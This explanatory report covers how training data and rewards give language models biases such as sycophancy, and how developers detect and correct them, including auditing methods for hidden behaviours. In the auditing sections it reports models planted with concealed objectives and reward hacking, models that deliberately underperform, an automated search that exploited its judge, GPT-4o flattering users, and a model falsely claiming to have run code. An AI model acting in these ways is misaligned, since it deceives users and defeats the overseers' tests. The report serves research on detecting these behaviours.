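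The prompts for this test came from Dolci, so the high R² shows only that the method predicts changes in situations like those in the training data. The method may not predict behaviour in situations the data hardly covers, such as the repeated challenges that exposed sycophancy in Olmo 3.

The first version correctly predicted that the data would weaken the model's refusals of unsafe requests. The second found several narrower habits, including invented web links in answers on sensitive subjects and flattery in conversations about physics. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that the model responded with praise to nonsensical or pseudo-profound physics questions, which it had answered neutrally before DPO.

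General tests of sycophancy showed little sign of this. Bhalla and colleagues found that the model already scored high on them before DPO and that DPO changed the scores only slightly. Blank and colleagues found the large increase with the same data, but in a different model and a different kind of sycophancy, giving in when challenged. So whether Dolci makes a model more sycophantic seems to depend on the model and the kind of sycophancy.

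The narrow habits were hard to prevent even after they had been found. Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop the model from learning four of them. The best method for each reduced the habit on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the invented links. They had treated the reward as a sum of independent contributions from different concepts, but flattery about physics overlaps with flattery in general and with ordinary politeness. The data also contained few examples that would let a method separate these. Stronger penalties on sycophancy only returned it to roughly its level before DPO, and very strong penalties made the model less capable.

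Another habit, writing a peculiar kind of fan fiction, had a cause outside the dataset Bhalla and colleagues were examining. Some preference pairs encouraged it, but filtering them out did not fully stop it from growing. The researchers then found a much larger group of similar examples in the earlier fine-tuning data. This resembles Rosser and Lee's second explanation, in which a later stage of training brings out something the model has already learned. Tracing a habit across stages requires the data and intermediate models from each one. Ai2 (2026), the institute that develops Olmo, publishes both, but most leading developers do not.

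The probes that Kowal and colleagues tested can also rank data before training, since they need only the starting model. But the user has to choose the concept first, so the probes would not have revealed the flattery about physics to someone who wasn't looking for it. They can still be useful for a known risk. Kowal and colleagues ranked a public collection of human-written conversations by how likely each was to make a model malicious, then trained Qwen2-7B on the safest 5%. The resulting model followed instructions as well as one trained on the full collection, and scored 0.8 out of 100 for malice, compared with 2.3 for the other model.

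## Why tests of the finished model miss a bias

Data attribution starts from a behaviour that somebody has noticed. Developers largely rely on tests of the finished model to find such behaviours, and these tests can miss a bias for three reasons. The biased behaviour may be too rare to appear in the test, it may occur only in situations nobody thought to include, or the people or models scoring the test may prefer the biased answers. Collecting more responses helps when the behaviour is rare, but it doesn't correct a biased scorer.

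### How many responses a test needs

If a model shows a behaviour in a share *p* of its responses, the chance that *n* independent responses all lack it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

A developer needs to sample about 300 responses for a 95% chance of seeing, even once, a behaviour that occurs in 1% of them. If none of the 300 shows the behaviour, the developer can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 1%.

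Detecting a change takes far more responses. Suppose the old model shows a habit 2% of the time and the new one 3%. For an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, the number of responses needed from each model is

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

which comes to about 3,800. The table applies both formulas to behaviours that become half as common again.

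| Old rate and new rate | Responses needed to see the old rate once | Responses needed per model to detect the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 14 | 290 |
| 2% and 3% | 149 | 3,800 |
| 0.2% and 0.3% | 1,500 | 39,000 |
| 0.02% and 0.03% | 15,000 | 390,000 |

With 1,000 responses from each model, a developer would almost certainly detect the first increase but miss the second about 70% of the time.

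Users collectively see far more responses than testers do. A test of 10,000 responses has about a 90% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000, but a service that gives ten million responses a day will show it about a hundred times. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, where the 3/*p* rule requires between 300,000 and three billion responses. Sampling on this scale is possible for a very small model. *PosteriorBench* (2026) drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a billion in all, to get reliable examples of seven rare behaviours, such as profanity or stray Chinese characters.

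Other methods take less computation but have their own limitations. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) builds an unsafe version of the model to help estimate how often the original misbehaves, which requires access to the weights. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each test prompt is to produce the behaviour and extrapolates to a much larger number of prompts, on the assumption that future prompts will resemble those in the test. Searching directly for the worst prompts finds failures but, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out, doesn't show how probable they are in ordinary use.

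All of these methods require the developer to name the behaviour in advance. The 3/*p* rule also assumes that the test prompts are like the ones users write. If a model misbehaves only on questions about one subject, no number of responses on other subjects will reveal it.

### Too many places to look

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this problem with a classifier that accepts every black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. If the four groups are equally large, it accepts half of the men, half of the women, half of the black people and half of the white people. It therefore passes separate tests for race and gender bias, even though it rejects every black woman.

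Two yes/no attributes have only four combinations, which anyone can check, but twenty have 2²⁰, or just over a million. To compare groups, Kearns and colleagues calculate each group's violation by multiplying its share of the population, α, by the gap, β, between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. In the example, each of the four groups has a violation of 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. This definition lets auditors ignore very small groups, for which they would have too little data. It also means a classifier can reject everyone in a group that makes up 0.1% of the population, and the violation for that group will still be at most 0.001.

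Under that definition, the amount of data is not the main obstacle. By a standard bound, a sample of about 18,000 people is enough to estimate, within one percentage point and with 95% confidence, the share of the population that both belongs to a particular group and receives a positive decision. About 88,000 people are enough to estimate this share for all million groups at once, because the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

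Searching for a badly treated group is harder. A computer can check a million groups one by one, but each additional attribute doubles the number, and attributes such as income can define infinitely many groups. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a badly treated group is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule of a given type that predicts labels somewhat better than chance, when even the best such rule may be far from perfect.

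The connection is easiest to see for a classifier that accepts half of all people. Take a group with an above-average acceptance rate, and predict "accepted" for everyone in it and "rejected" for everyone else. The accuracy of these predictions is

$$\frac{1}{2} + 2\alpha\beta$$

For the black men in the example, this is 0.5 + 2 × 0.125, or 75%. Finding a group with a large violation is therefore equivalent to finding a good prediction rule.

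Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm solves this learning problem quickly on every dataset, even for groups defined by simple combinations of attributes. The same is therefore true of auditing. This worst-case result leaves open whether fast audits would fail on real datasets. Ordinary methods such as regression often succeed on learning problems that are hard in the worst case. Because the equivalence between learning and auditing applies to each dataset separately, a method that learns well on a dataset can also audit well on it.

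Kearns and colleagues tried this on data about 1,994 American communities, to predict which had high rates of violent crime. An auditor based on linear regression searched for unfairly treated groups, considering any group that a linear rule over 18 attributes, mostly about race, could define. The classifier then had to correct the unfairness the auditor found. Depending on how much unfairness they allowed, the classifier's error ranged from 12%, with a fairness violation of 0.025, to 21%, with essentially no violation that the auditor could find. Always predicting low crime would have given an error of about 30%.

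Anyone can verify an audit's finding that a group is treated badly, but an audit that finds no such group may have missed one. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that in later experiments, classifiers made with common fairness methods often passed tests on single attributes while still treating groups defined by combinations of attributes very unequally.

For a language model, the groups are kinds of prompt, and nobody has a complete list of the attributes that define them. A model can flatter users who ask about physics, as one trained on Olmo 3's preference data did, and still score normally on general tests of sycophancy.

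Automated search can cover some of this space. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogues over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour that the research group Transluce found by searching for prompts that trigger them in six openly available models. In one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about the ethics of an overcrowded lifeboat. Some behaviours appeared in only 1% of responses to the relevant prompts, while others appeared consistently.

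The search used a judge model to decide whether a response showed the behaviour. Chowdhury and colleagues found that automated search often exploited gaps in the judge's instructions, much as a policy exploits mistakes in a reward model. People therefore had to review the results and revise the instructions over several rounds. Unplanned behaviours are common enough that the search catalogued many of them, but the share it missed is unknown because nobody knows how many exist.

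### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through testing. Results generally looked good in the offline evaluations, which use fixed datasets to measure things like mathematics, coding and personality, and in the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model. The safety evaluations that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy.

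Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They were mainly concerned about changes in tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and released the model.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. According to OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also acknowledged that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

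Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were also among the measures OpenAI used in its A/B tests. If users rate flattery highly, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the same kind of ratings then make it look better in the test. A larger test would only have measured users' approval more precisely. OpenAI published no figures, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed to the change in behaviour or to the test results.

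OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. Early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear by Sunday, so the company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would give hands-on testing more weight. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good.

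The bias was obvious enough that a couple of days of normal use exposed it, but the release tests missed it because none of them measured it. A sycophancy test should help prevent a repeat, but it would not have caught the increase in goblins later that year.

### Paired tests

Before relying on a reward model, developers can check it for bias with a paired test, in which they give it two versions of a response that differ in one feature and see which scores higher. Comparing ordinary responses is less informative. Longer answers, for example, tend to contain more information, so the model may score them higher for that reason rather than for their length.

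Bharadwaj and colleagues obtained their results on lists and jargon in this way, and also tested length, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model asked to add jargon to a response may also change its style or fix its mistakes. The researchers therefore had the model rewrite each response twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that both versions had gone through similar incidental changes.

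For each feature, they used 100 questions and took the majority vote of three people on each pair. They then calculated how often the reward model disagreed with the people:

$$\text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

Here *mᵢ* is 1 if the model prefers the version of response *i* with more of the feature, and *hᵢ* is 1 if most of the people do. Each is 0 otherwise.

The average across the five features was 39.4% for four reward models trained on the same public preference data. For sycophancy, the reward models preferred the flattering version about as often as people did, yet disagreed with them on roughly 40% of the pairs. A model can therefore favor a feature at the right overall rate and still favor it in the wrong cases. Some of the disagreement may come from noise in the human judgments, since each was a majority vote of three people.

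When used as judges, the language models Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the more sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who used one of these models to grade a chatbot could therefore have mistaken an increase in flattery for an improvement.

A paired test measures only how the feature itself affects the score. It can miss a bias like the one in Hahm and colleagues' experiments, where even reward models that tended to penalise the keyword made it more common. To detect such a bias, a developer also has to score the policy's own responses and check which features accompany high rewards.

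### Retraining on rewritten pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to remove the biases they had found. They took preference pairs in which neither response showed a feature and rewrote the rejected response to add it. The new pair therefore taught the reward model to prefer a response without the feature. They fine-tuned the reward models on a mix of these pairs and ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots.

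| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. On average, the models' rate of preferring the version with more of a feature differed from people's by 10.0 percentage points, down from 20.5. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Training against length, jargon and vagueness together also improved all three.

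The last two rows of the table show overcorrection. Before retraining, the reward models preferred sycophantic responses somewhat less often than people did, and preferred lists about equally often. The new pairs nevertheless taught them to avoid both features. Disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists. With only 100 pairs per feature, chance could account for some of these increases.

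Whether the sycophancy result is a failure depends on the standard. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured success by agreement with people, but people may like flattery more than a developer wants the reward model to favour it. That developer would have to specify a different target.

The study covers only single questions in English, and it used a language model to exaggerate the features it tested. Its results may therefore not apply to sycophancy that develops over a conversation. More fundamentally, a paired test can examine only a feature that somebody has already chosen to test.

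### Audits for unknown behaviours

To test whether auditors can find an unknown behaviour, researchers plant one in a model and don't tell the auditors what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 test by Marks and colleagues in which three of four human teams found the model's hidden objective, a form of reward hacking. In a separate study, auditors who could only converse with the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

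Such games need skilled people, who cannot play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an automated investigator. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it rarely admitted to. Some behaviours, such as flattery or self-promotion, appeared in many responses. Others, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers at one company, depended on the situation.

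The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could talk to the audited model and use one other tool, and then had to name ten possible behaviours. The audit succeeded if any of the ten was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the audit 16 times for each model and tool.

| Tool available in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with openings from a second model | 58.0% |
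| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Completing a reply whose first words a second model chose | 51.6% |
| Reading summaries of standard test conversations | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools in the table all used a second model to produce many varied inputs. When the investigator wrote the inputs itself, the same techniques were no better than chat alone. The investigator did not use the raw-text tool at all two thirds of the time. Much of the improvement therefore came from trying many different inputs.

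Success rates varied greatly by behaviour. Using chat alone, the investigator identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17. With summaries of standard test conversations, the first number fell to 37 and the second rose to 41. The summaries helped the investigator notice some behaviours but led it to neglect others it would otherwise have found. After reading the summaries, it made only about a third as many enquiries of its own.

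The investigator sometimes drew the wrong conclusion even from clear evidence. One model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described exactly this, but the investigator interpreted it as sycophancy. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one.

The scoring behind the 58.0% figure is lenient in one way, because an investigator with one right guess and nine wrong ones counts as successful, even though a developer would still have to test all ten. It is also strict, because Llama had quirks of its own before the researchers planted any, and an investigator that correctly reported one of those but missed the planted quirk would have failed. A more capable investigator might do considerably better with the same tools.

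### Do planted behaviours resemble accidental ones?

The behaviours in AuditBench's models were planted through a short, narrow round of extra training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internal activity, which may make the planted behaviours easier to find than ones that emerge gradually from a large dataset. In their tests, success also depended heavily on whether a model had learned the behaviour from documents that described it or from conversations that demonstrated it. The raw-text tool led to success 86.6% of the time on one set of document-trained models, but on the hardest set of conversation-trained models, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

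However, these models might not show the behaviour equally strongly, and a strong habit is easier to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless quirks in small models with about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and mentions of submarines in any military context. They adjusted the training so that different versions of a quirk appeared about equally often when its subject came up. They then tried to identify the quirk from the models' internal activations while the models dealt with unrelated subjects.

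Success at identifying the quirks still varied widely between versions. The most realistic method mixed the quirk into the preference data of OLMo 2's normal DPO stage. For two of the four techniques, the quirks it produced were the hardest or second-hardest to identify in essentially every comparison.

Quirks were even harder to detect after being passed from one model to another. Szablewski and colleagues trained new models (students) on the responses of models with a quirk (teachers), giving each student a different base model from its teacher's to avoid subliminal learning. One detection technique, in which a second language model answers questions about the first one's activations, had an average accuracy of 41.1% on the teachers and 16.3% on the students. When the teacher had learned its quirk through DPO, accuracy on the student was only 5.6%. They suggest that the teachers' training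 data had an unnatural style that left recognisable traces, while the students learned the quirk from otherwise normal responses.

Ordinary training pipelines also rely heavily on responses from other models. Success rates on narrowly trained models may therefore overstate how easy it is to find a bias that a model picked up from such responses, as Olmo 3 apparently did with sycophancy. But the experiments found no single rule for what makes a quirk hard to detect. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made identification harder in two comparisons, made it easier in two, and made little difference in four. The ranking of methods also changed with the quirk and the base model. Both base models were small, and the study tested techniques that read activations, so its results may not apply to auditors who only converse with a large model.

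Accidental biases can also be easier to find than planted ones. Researchers made the AuditBench models unlikely to admit their planted behaviour, whereas a model with an accidental habit, such as mentioning goblins, shows it to anyone who happens to ask the right sort of question.

### Testing a model by training it

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, propose a test that does not require the right question. They fine-tune the model on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour but allow only a small, randomly chosen share of the adjustable weights to change. The idea is that a model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context needs less change to show it everywhere. The measure is

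$$R = \frac{\text{score after training a share } p \text{ of the weights}}{\text{score after training all of them}}$$

where the score is how strongly the model shows the behaviour on new prompts. Dividing by the result of full training allows for the fact that some behaviours are easier to learn than others. A high *R* compared with other models or other behaviours suggests that the behaviour was already there.

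Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only under a certain kind of system prompt, along with five controls that never misbehaved. Ten standard prompting techniques did not distinguish the two groups. When they fine-tuned 5% of the weights, every model with a hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its control. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they came from, even though the training examples were only related to the planted behaviours.

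The test also worked on behaviours that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code it has not run. Transluce's search had found prompts that trigger this, but none that made the model lash out or recommend hard drugs. After Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the weights, *R* was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. Gemma 3 27B, which expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation, likewise learned to express distress more readily than two other models did.

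The test works only if it changes the right share of the weights. The model learns nothing if too few weights change, but any model learns the behaviour if too many do. For Gemma, the best share varied from 5% in a comparison with two unrelated habits to 15–25% in the comparison with other models. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the test gives false alarms or misses a behaviour, or compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

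The method partly solves the problem of having too many prompts to check, because the auditor doesn't need to know which ones trigger the behaviour. But the auditor does need a separate dataset of examples for each behaviour. An auditor could have used the method to test GPT-4o for sycophancy only if someone had already suspected it.

### Finding problems after release

Users of a released model write a wider variety of prompts than testers do. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searches users' conversations for problems without a list of what to expect. It uses reasoning models to find conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then to assess whether ChatGPT did something to cause it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's published rules for its models. OpenAI also groups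 similar cases to find patterns.

Some of the problems were hard to see in a single response. In one conversation, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row by asking whether the user wanted it to continue, when it could have just continued. Each question was harmless, but the repetition was annoying. The method also recovered known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 from conversation text alone. More capable judges detected more real problems, and Sheahan suggests that even o1, a leading model about a year earlier, was not good enough for this work.

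The search can find a bias only after users have encountered it. It starts with conversations in which the user's mood worsened, so it is more likely to find biases that upset people. Users may enjoy flattery, at least at first, so a conversation with a sycophantic model may show no drop in mood. The judges did find some faults that users had apparently not noticed, but only in conversations where the user's mood had worsened for some reason.

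## What correction can and cannot repair

Developers who have found a bias can change the training data, the reward, the model's weights or the instructions the model receives in use.

| Where the remedy acts | What the developer has to know first | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which examples or which source cause the bias | Anything the model learned at an earlier stage |
| Reward | How to detect the behaviour in a response | The rate at which the base policy already shows it |
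| Weights | What the behaviour looks like or, for one method, only which model wrote the data | The data and the reward, from which the next model can learn the bias again |
| Instructions | How to describe the behaviour | The weights |

### Changing the data

Deleting examples works if a recognisable set of them causes the behaviour, as it did for OLMo 2's harmful compliance. But a filter can fail to remove a bias and add a skew of its own. Egan and colleagues told the model Qwen2.5-7B to love lions and had it continue lists of human names. GPT-4.1 then rejected any list that seemed to refer to lions, however subtly, which removed more than three quarters of the lists. Before filtering, 7.9% of the names were Lionel and 6.0% were Leo. Neither name appeared after filtering, and nor did Alison or Lyle, which have no obvious connection with lions. Student models trained on filtered lists still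 strongly picked up their teacher model's favourite animal, for all nine animals tested.

Developers can also rewrite responses or add counterfactual pairs. Doing so reduced reward models' preference for jargon but overcorrected how they scored lists. Any of these changes affects only later training. If the model learned the bias at an earlier stage, cleaner data at a later one may not remove it.

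### The smallest correction to a reward

A developer can also leave the preference data alone and correct the reward that a model learned from it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops sycophancy from growing. Take a prompt in which the user holds a false belief. In the base policy, a share *p*₁ of the responses agree with the user and a share *p*₀ correct the mistake. As before, *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the averages of *e*^(β*r*) in the two groups. Under ideal optimisation, the share of agreeing responses becomes

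$$\frac{p_1 m_1}{p_1 m_1 + p_0 m_0}$$

Now subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing response. This multiplies *e*^(β*r*) by *e*^(−βλ) for each of them, so *m*₁ becomes *e*^(−βλ)*m*₁. The share stays at *p*₁ if this new average equals *m*₀, which gives

$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

If *m*₁ is already smaller than *m*₀, optimisation reduces agreement without help and the penalty is zero.

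When the reward model gives every agreeing response the same bonus *d* and the scores are otherwise alike, the ratio *m*₁/*m*₀ is *e*^(β*d*), and the right penalty is *d*. When the scores are uneven, the penalty also depends on β. In the earlier example, every agreeing response scores 1, while one correcting response in a hundred scores 5 and the rest score 0. The right penalty is 0.79 at a β of 0.5. At a β of 2 it is zero, because the rare high-scoring corrections already reduce agreement. A developer who changes the strength of optimisation therefore has to recalculate the penalty.

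Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction changes the outcome of training as little as possible. Let π\* be the policy that uncorrected training aims for, π_NA the policy that corrected training aims for, and *A* an indicator that is 1 for agreement and 0 for correction. For any other policy π,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{NA}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{NA}}\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\lambda^*\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{NA}}}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[A]\big)$$

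When the penalty is positive, π_NA agrees exactly as often as the base policy. If π agrees no more often than that, the last term is nonnegative. KL divergence is also nonnegative, so π is at least as far from π\* as π_NA is. The penalty also preserves the relative probabilities that training produces within each group. If training makes a clear correction ten times as likely as a muddled one, it remains ten times as likely after the penalty, because the penalty changes both probabilities by the same factor.

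The result holds for the ideal policy, which real training only approximates. The correction also stops a bias from growing but doesn't shrink it, so a model that endorsed 20% of its users' false beliefs before training would still endorse 20% afterwards. And the formula doesn't account for why the agreeing responses score well. In the earlier example of a brand that appears in better answers, it would subtract one point from every answer with the brand, removing the entire advantage those answers had gained through their quality.

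Nobody has yet tested the minimal correction in a full training run. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not suit new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with a false belief. It keeps average agreement at its original level, though agreement can still rise on some prompts and fall on others. Papadatos and Freedman had already tried a penalty of this general form in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward, and found that best-of-N selection then produced less sycophancy. It is still unknown whether the smaller, calculated correction preserves more of the benefits of training.

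Either version needs a reliable way to detect agreement during training, and a way to tell that the user's belief is false. Developers could detect agreement with a language model acting as a judge, a small trained classifier, or the model's own activations. Shapira and colleagues expect all of these methods to make mistakes, because a response can endorse a belief by omission, and soft endorsement looks much like neutrality.

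Optimisation would exploit such mistakes. Suppose the base policy agrees 20% of the time, agreement earns a bonus with β*d* = 3, and the penalty cancels the bonus exactly, but the detector misses one agreeing response in ten. The missed responses make up 2% of all responses and keep their bonus, so they become 20 times as likely relative to the rest. Agreement rises to 42%, well below the 83% that training would reach without a penalty, but still twice the original rate. The rate measured by the detector would fall from 18% to 13%, so a developer needs a separate test to check whether the penalty worked.

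### Retraining the last layer

If a model has learned the right features but relies on the wrong ones, developers may need to change only a small part of its weights. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson showed this for image classifiers in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). In one dataset they used, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land, so a network learns to classify birds partly by background. The network's last layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the features from earlier layers.

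Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the network's last layer on a small dataset in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. Accuracy on the most difficult combination rose from about 75% to about 93%. This matched the accuracy of methods that retrain the whole network, with a small fraction of the computation.

The repair was possible because the network had learned to recognise the birds as well as the backgrounds. Someone also had to know that backgrounds were the problem and label examples accordingly. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar later found, in *Towards Last-Layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), that retraining the last layer can help a great deal even if the unusual combinations make up only a small part of the new set.

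An older result on word vectors shows how a repair of this general kind can look better than it is. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word's meaning, and early language software used such vectors as its input. In vectors learned from ordinary text, "nurse" lay closer to "she" and "engineer" closer to "he". A popular remedy took the direction *g* from "he" to "she", scaled to length one, and removed it from every word *w* that should be neutral:

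$$w' = w - \langle w, g\rangle\, g$$

The corrected vectors had no component along *g*, so they scored perfectly on a test that measured bias along *g*. In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that had leaned most towards each gender and had an algorithm sort their corrected vectors into two clusters, giving it no gender labels. The clusters matched the original leanings for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the correction. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to other words with the same stereotype, such as "receptionist". A model trained on these vectors could learn the stereotype from those similarities.

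The bird classifier also still contains information about backgrounds, but its new last layer uses that information much less. The main difference between the two repairs is that Kirichenko and colleagues corrected the part of the network that makes the decision, whereas the word vectors were inputs to other models. If someone later fine-tuned the repaired bird classifier on skewed photographs, it could easily start relying on backgrounds again.

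### Steering a model's activations

A language model has no single layer that chooses between flattery and correction, so its developers look for a direction in the activations instead. Lambert describes a method from *Persona Vectors* (2025) that needs only a written description of a trait, such as sycophancy. An automated process collects the model's activations for responses with the trait and for responses without it, and the difference between the two averages is the persona vector *v*:

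$$v = \bar a_{\text{with trait}} - \bar a_{\text{without trait}}, \qquad a' = a + \alpha v$$

The process calculates a vector for each layer and keeps the one, *v*, that changes the model's behaviour most. While the model is writing, a developer can add a multiple α of *v* to the activations. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. The developer can also monitor how far the activations move along *v*, which may show a trait emerging during a conversation or a training run.

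Steering doesn't change the weights, so the developer has to apply it whenever the model runs. It also leaves in place any part of the trait that lies outside *v*, the same limitation that Gonen and Goldberg found in word vectors. *Persona Vectors* reports that steering against a trait after training can lower a model's general ability.

Developers can also apply the vector during training, when they add the unwanted trait instead of subtracting it. Suppose that fitting a slightly sycophantic dataset requires a shift of 5 units along *v*. In ordinary fine-tuning, changes to the weights produce all 5. If the developer adds the 5 units with the vector, the model can fit the data without its weights moving in that direction, and the shift disappears when the developer removes the vector after training. If the developer adds only 3 units, the model keeps a shift of 2. Real networks won't follow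 this arithmetic exactly, but in the *Persona Vectors* experiments, this preventive steering limited unwanted traits with less damage to general ability than steering after training.

Inoculation prompting serves the same purpose through words. According to Egan and colleagues, developers add a system prompt to each training example, instructing the model to show the unwanted trait. Because the prompt accounts for the trait in the response, the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit. Both methods let developers keep data they cannot clean, but developers must identify the trait before training starts.

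### Removing a trait nobody has named

Egan and colleagues developed STIFLE, a method that does not require a description of the trait. It applies when one teacher model has written the training data and the student starts from the same weights as the teacher, as in subliminal learning. The teacher writes several datasets for different tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on each. Let Δ*ⱼ* be the change in weights from fine-tuning on dataset *j*. A trait that affects everything the teacher writes should appear in every Δ*ⱼ* to about the same degree, while skills such as coding, summarising or arithmetic should vary between datasets.

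Averaging the updates is not enough to find the trait, because the skills are usually much larger. STIFLE therefore also measures how much the *m* updates disagree in each direction, using a scatter matrix *S*, and divides by that disagreement:

$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\Delta_j, \qquad S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}(\Delta_j - \bar\Delta)(\Delta_j - \bar\Delta)^{\top}, \qquad \hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}$$

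The result *û* is the estimated direction of the trait.

For example, suppose one trait and one skill lie in perpendicular directions. The trait's size averages 1 across the datasets with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the skill's size averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2. The trait then accounts for only 4% of the average update's squared length. Dividing each average by its variance gives 1/0.01 = 100 for the trait and 5/4 = 1.25 for the skill, so the trait now accounts for more than 99.9% of the squared length.

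Egan and colleagues prove that the estimate is close to the true direction under three assumptions:

- The trait appears in every update with the same sign, and its relative variation is much smaller than that of any shared skill.
- The strength of the trait does not rise or fall with the strength of any skill across the datasets.
- Whatever is unique to each dataset cancels out in the average.

Relative variation is the variance divided by the squared mean, which is 0.01 for the trait in the example and 0.16 for the skill. The part of *û*'s squared length that points away from the trait is at most the square of the trait's relative variation divided by the skill's, plus a small error. In the example, the squared ratio is (0.01/0.16)², or about 0.4%. The theory also requires the number of separate shared skills to be at least two fewer than the number of datasets.

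For the experiments, Egan and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write data for ten tasks, including number sequences, lists of minerals, code and summaries of news stories. They did this for each of nine favourite animals. To test a task, they estimated *û* from the other nine tasks and subtracted a multiple α of that direction from the held-out task's update Δ:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta - \alpha\,\langle\Delta, \hat u\rangle\,\hat u$$

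In every task, some value of α up to 1 suppressed the preference. Performance held up in the nine tasks where they measured it. For each task they trained only a small set of added weights, using LoRA and at most 10,000 examples, so the method takes little compute compared with training a model from scratch.

Larger values of α help identify the trait. When α was between about 5 and 8, the model mentioned its animal even in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. Subtracting that much should have reversed the preference, so the direction may encode the animal as a subject as well as the model's liking for it. At still higher values, the model produced nonsense.

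A developer still has to recognise the trait from such answers, then write a test for that trait to find the smallest α that removes it. A fondness for whales is easy to spot in an answer about France, but a slight tendency to give in to users might not be. STIFLE also returns a direction even when there is no hidden trait, so Egan and colleagues describe it as a screening method.

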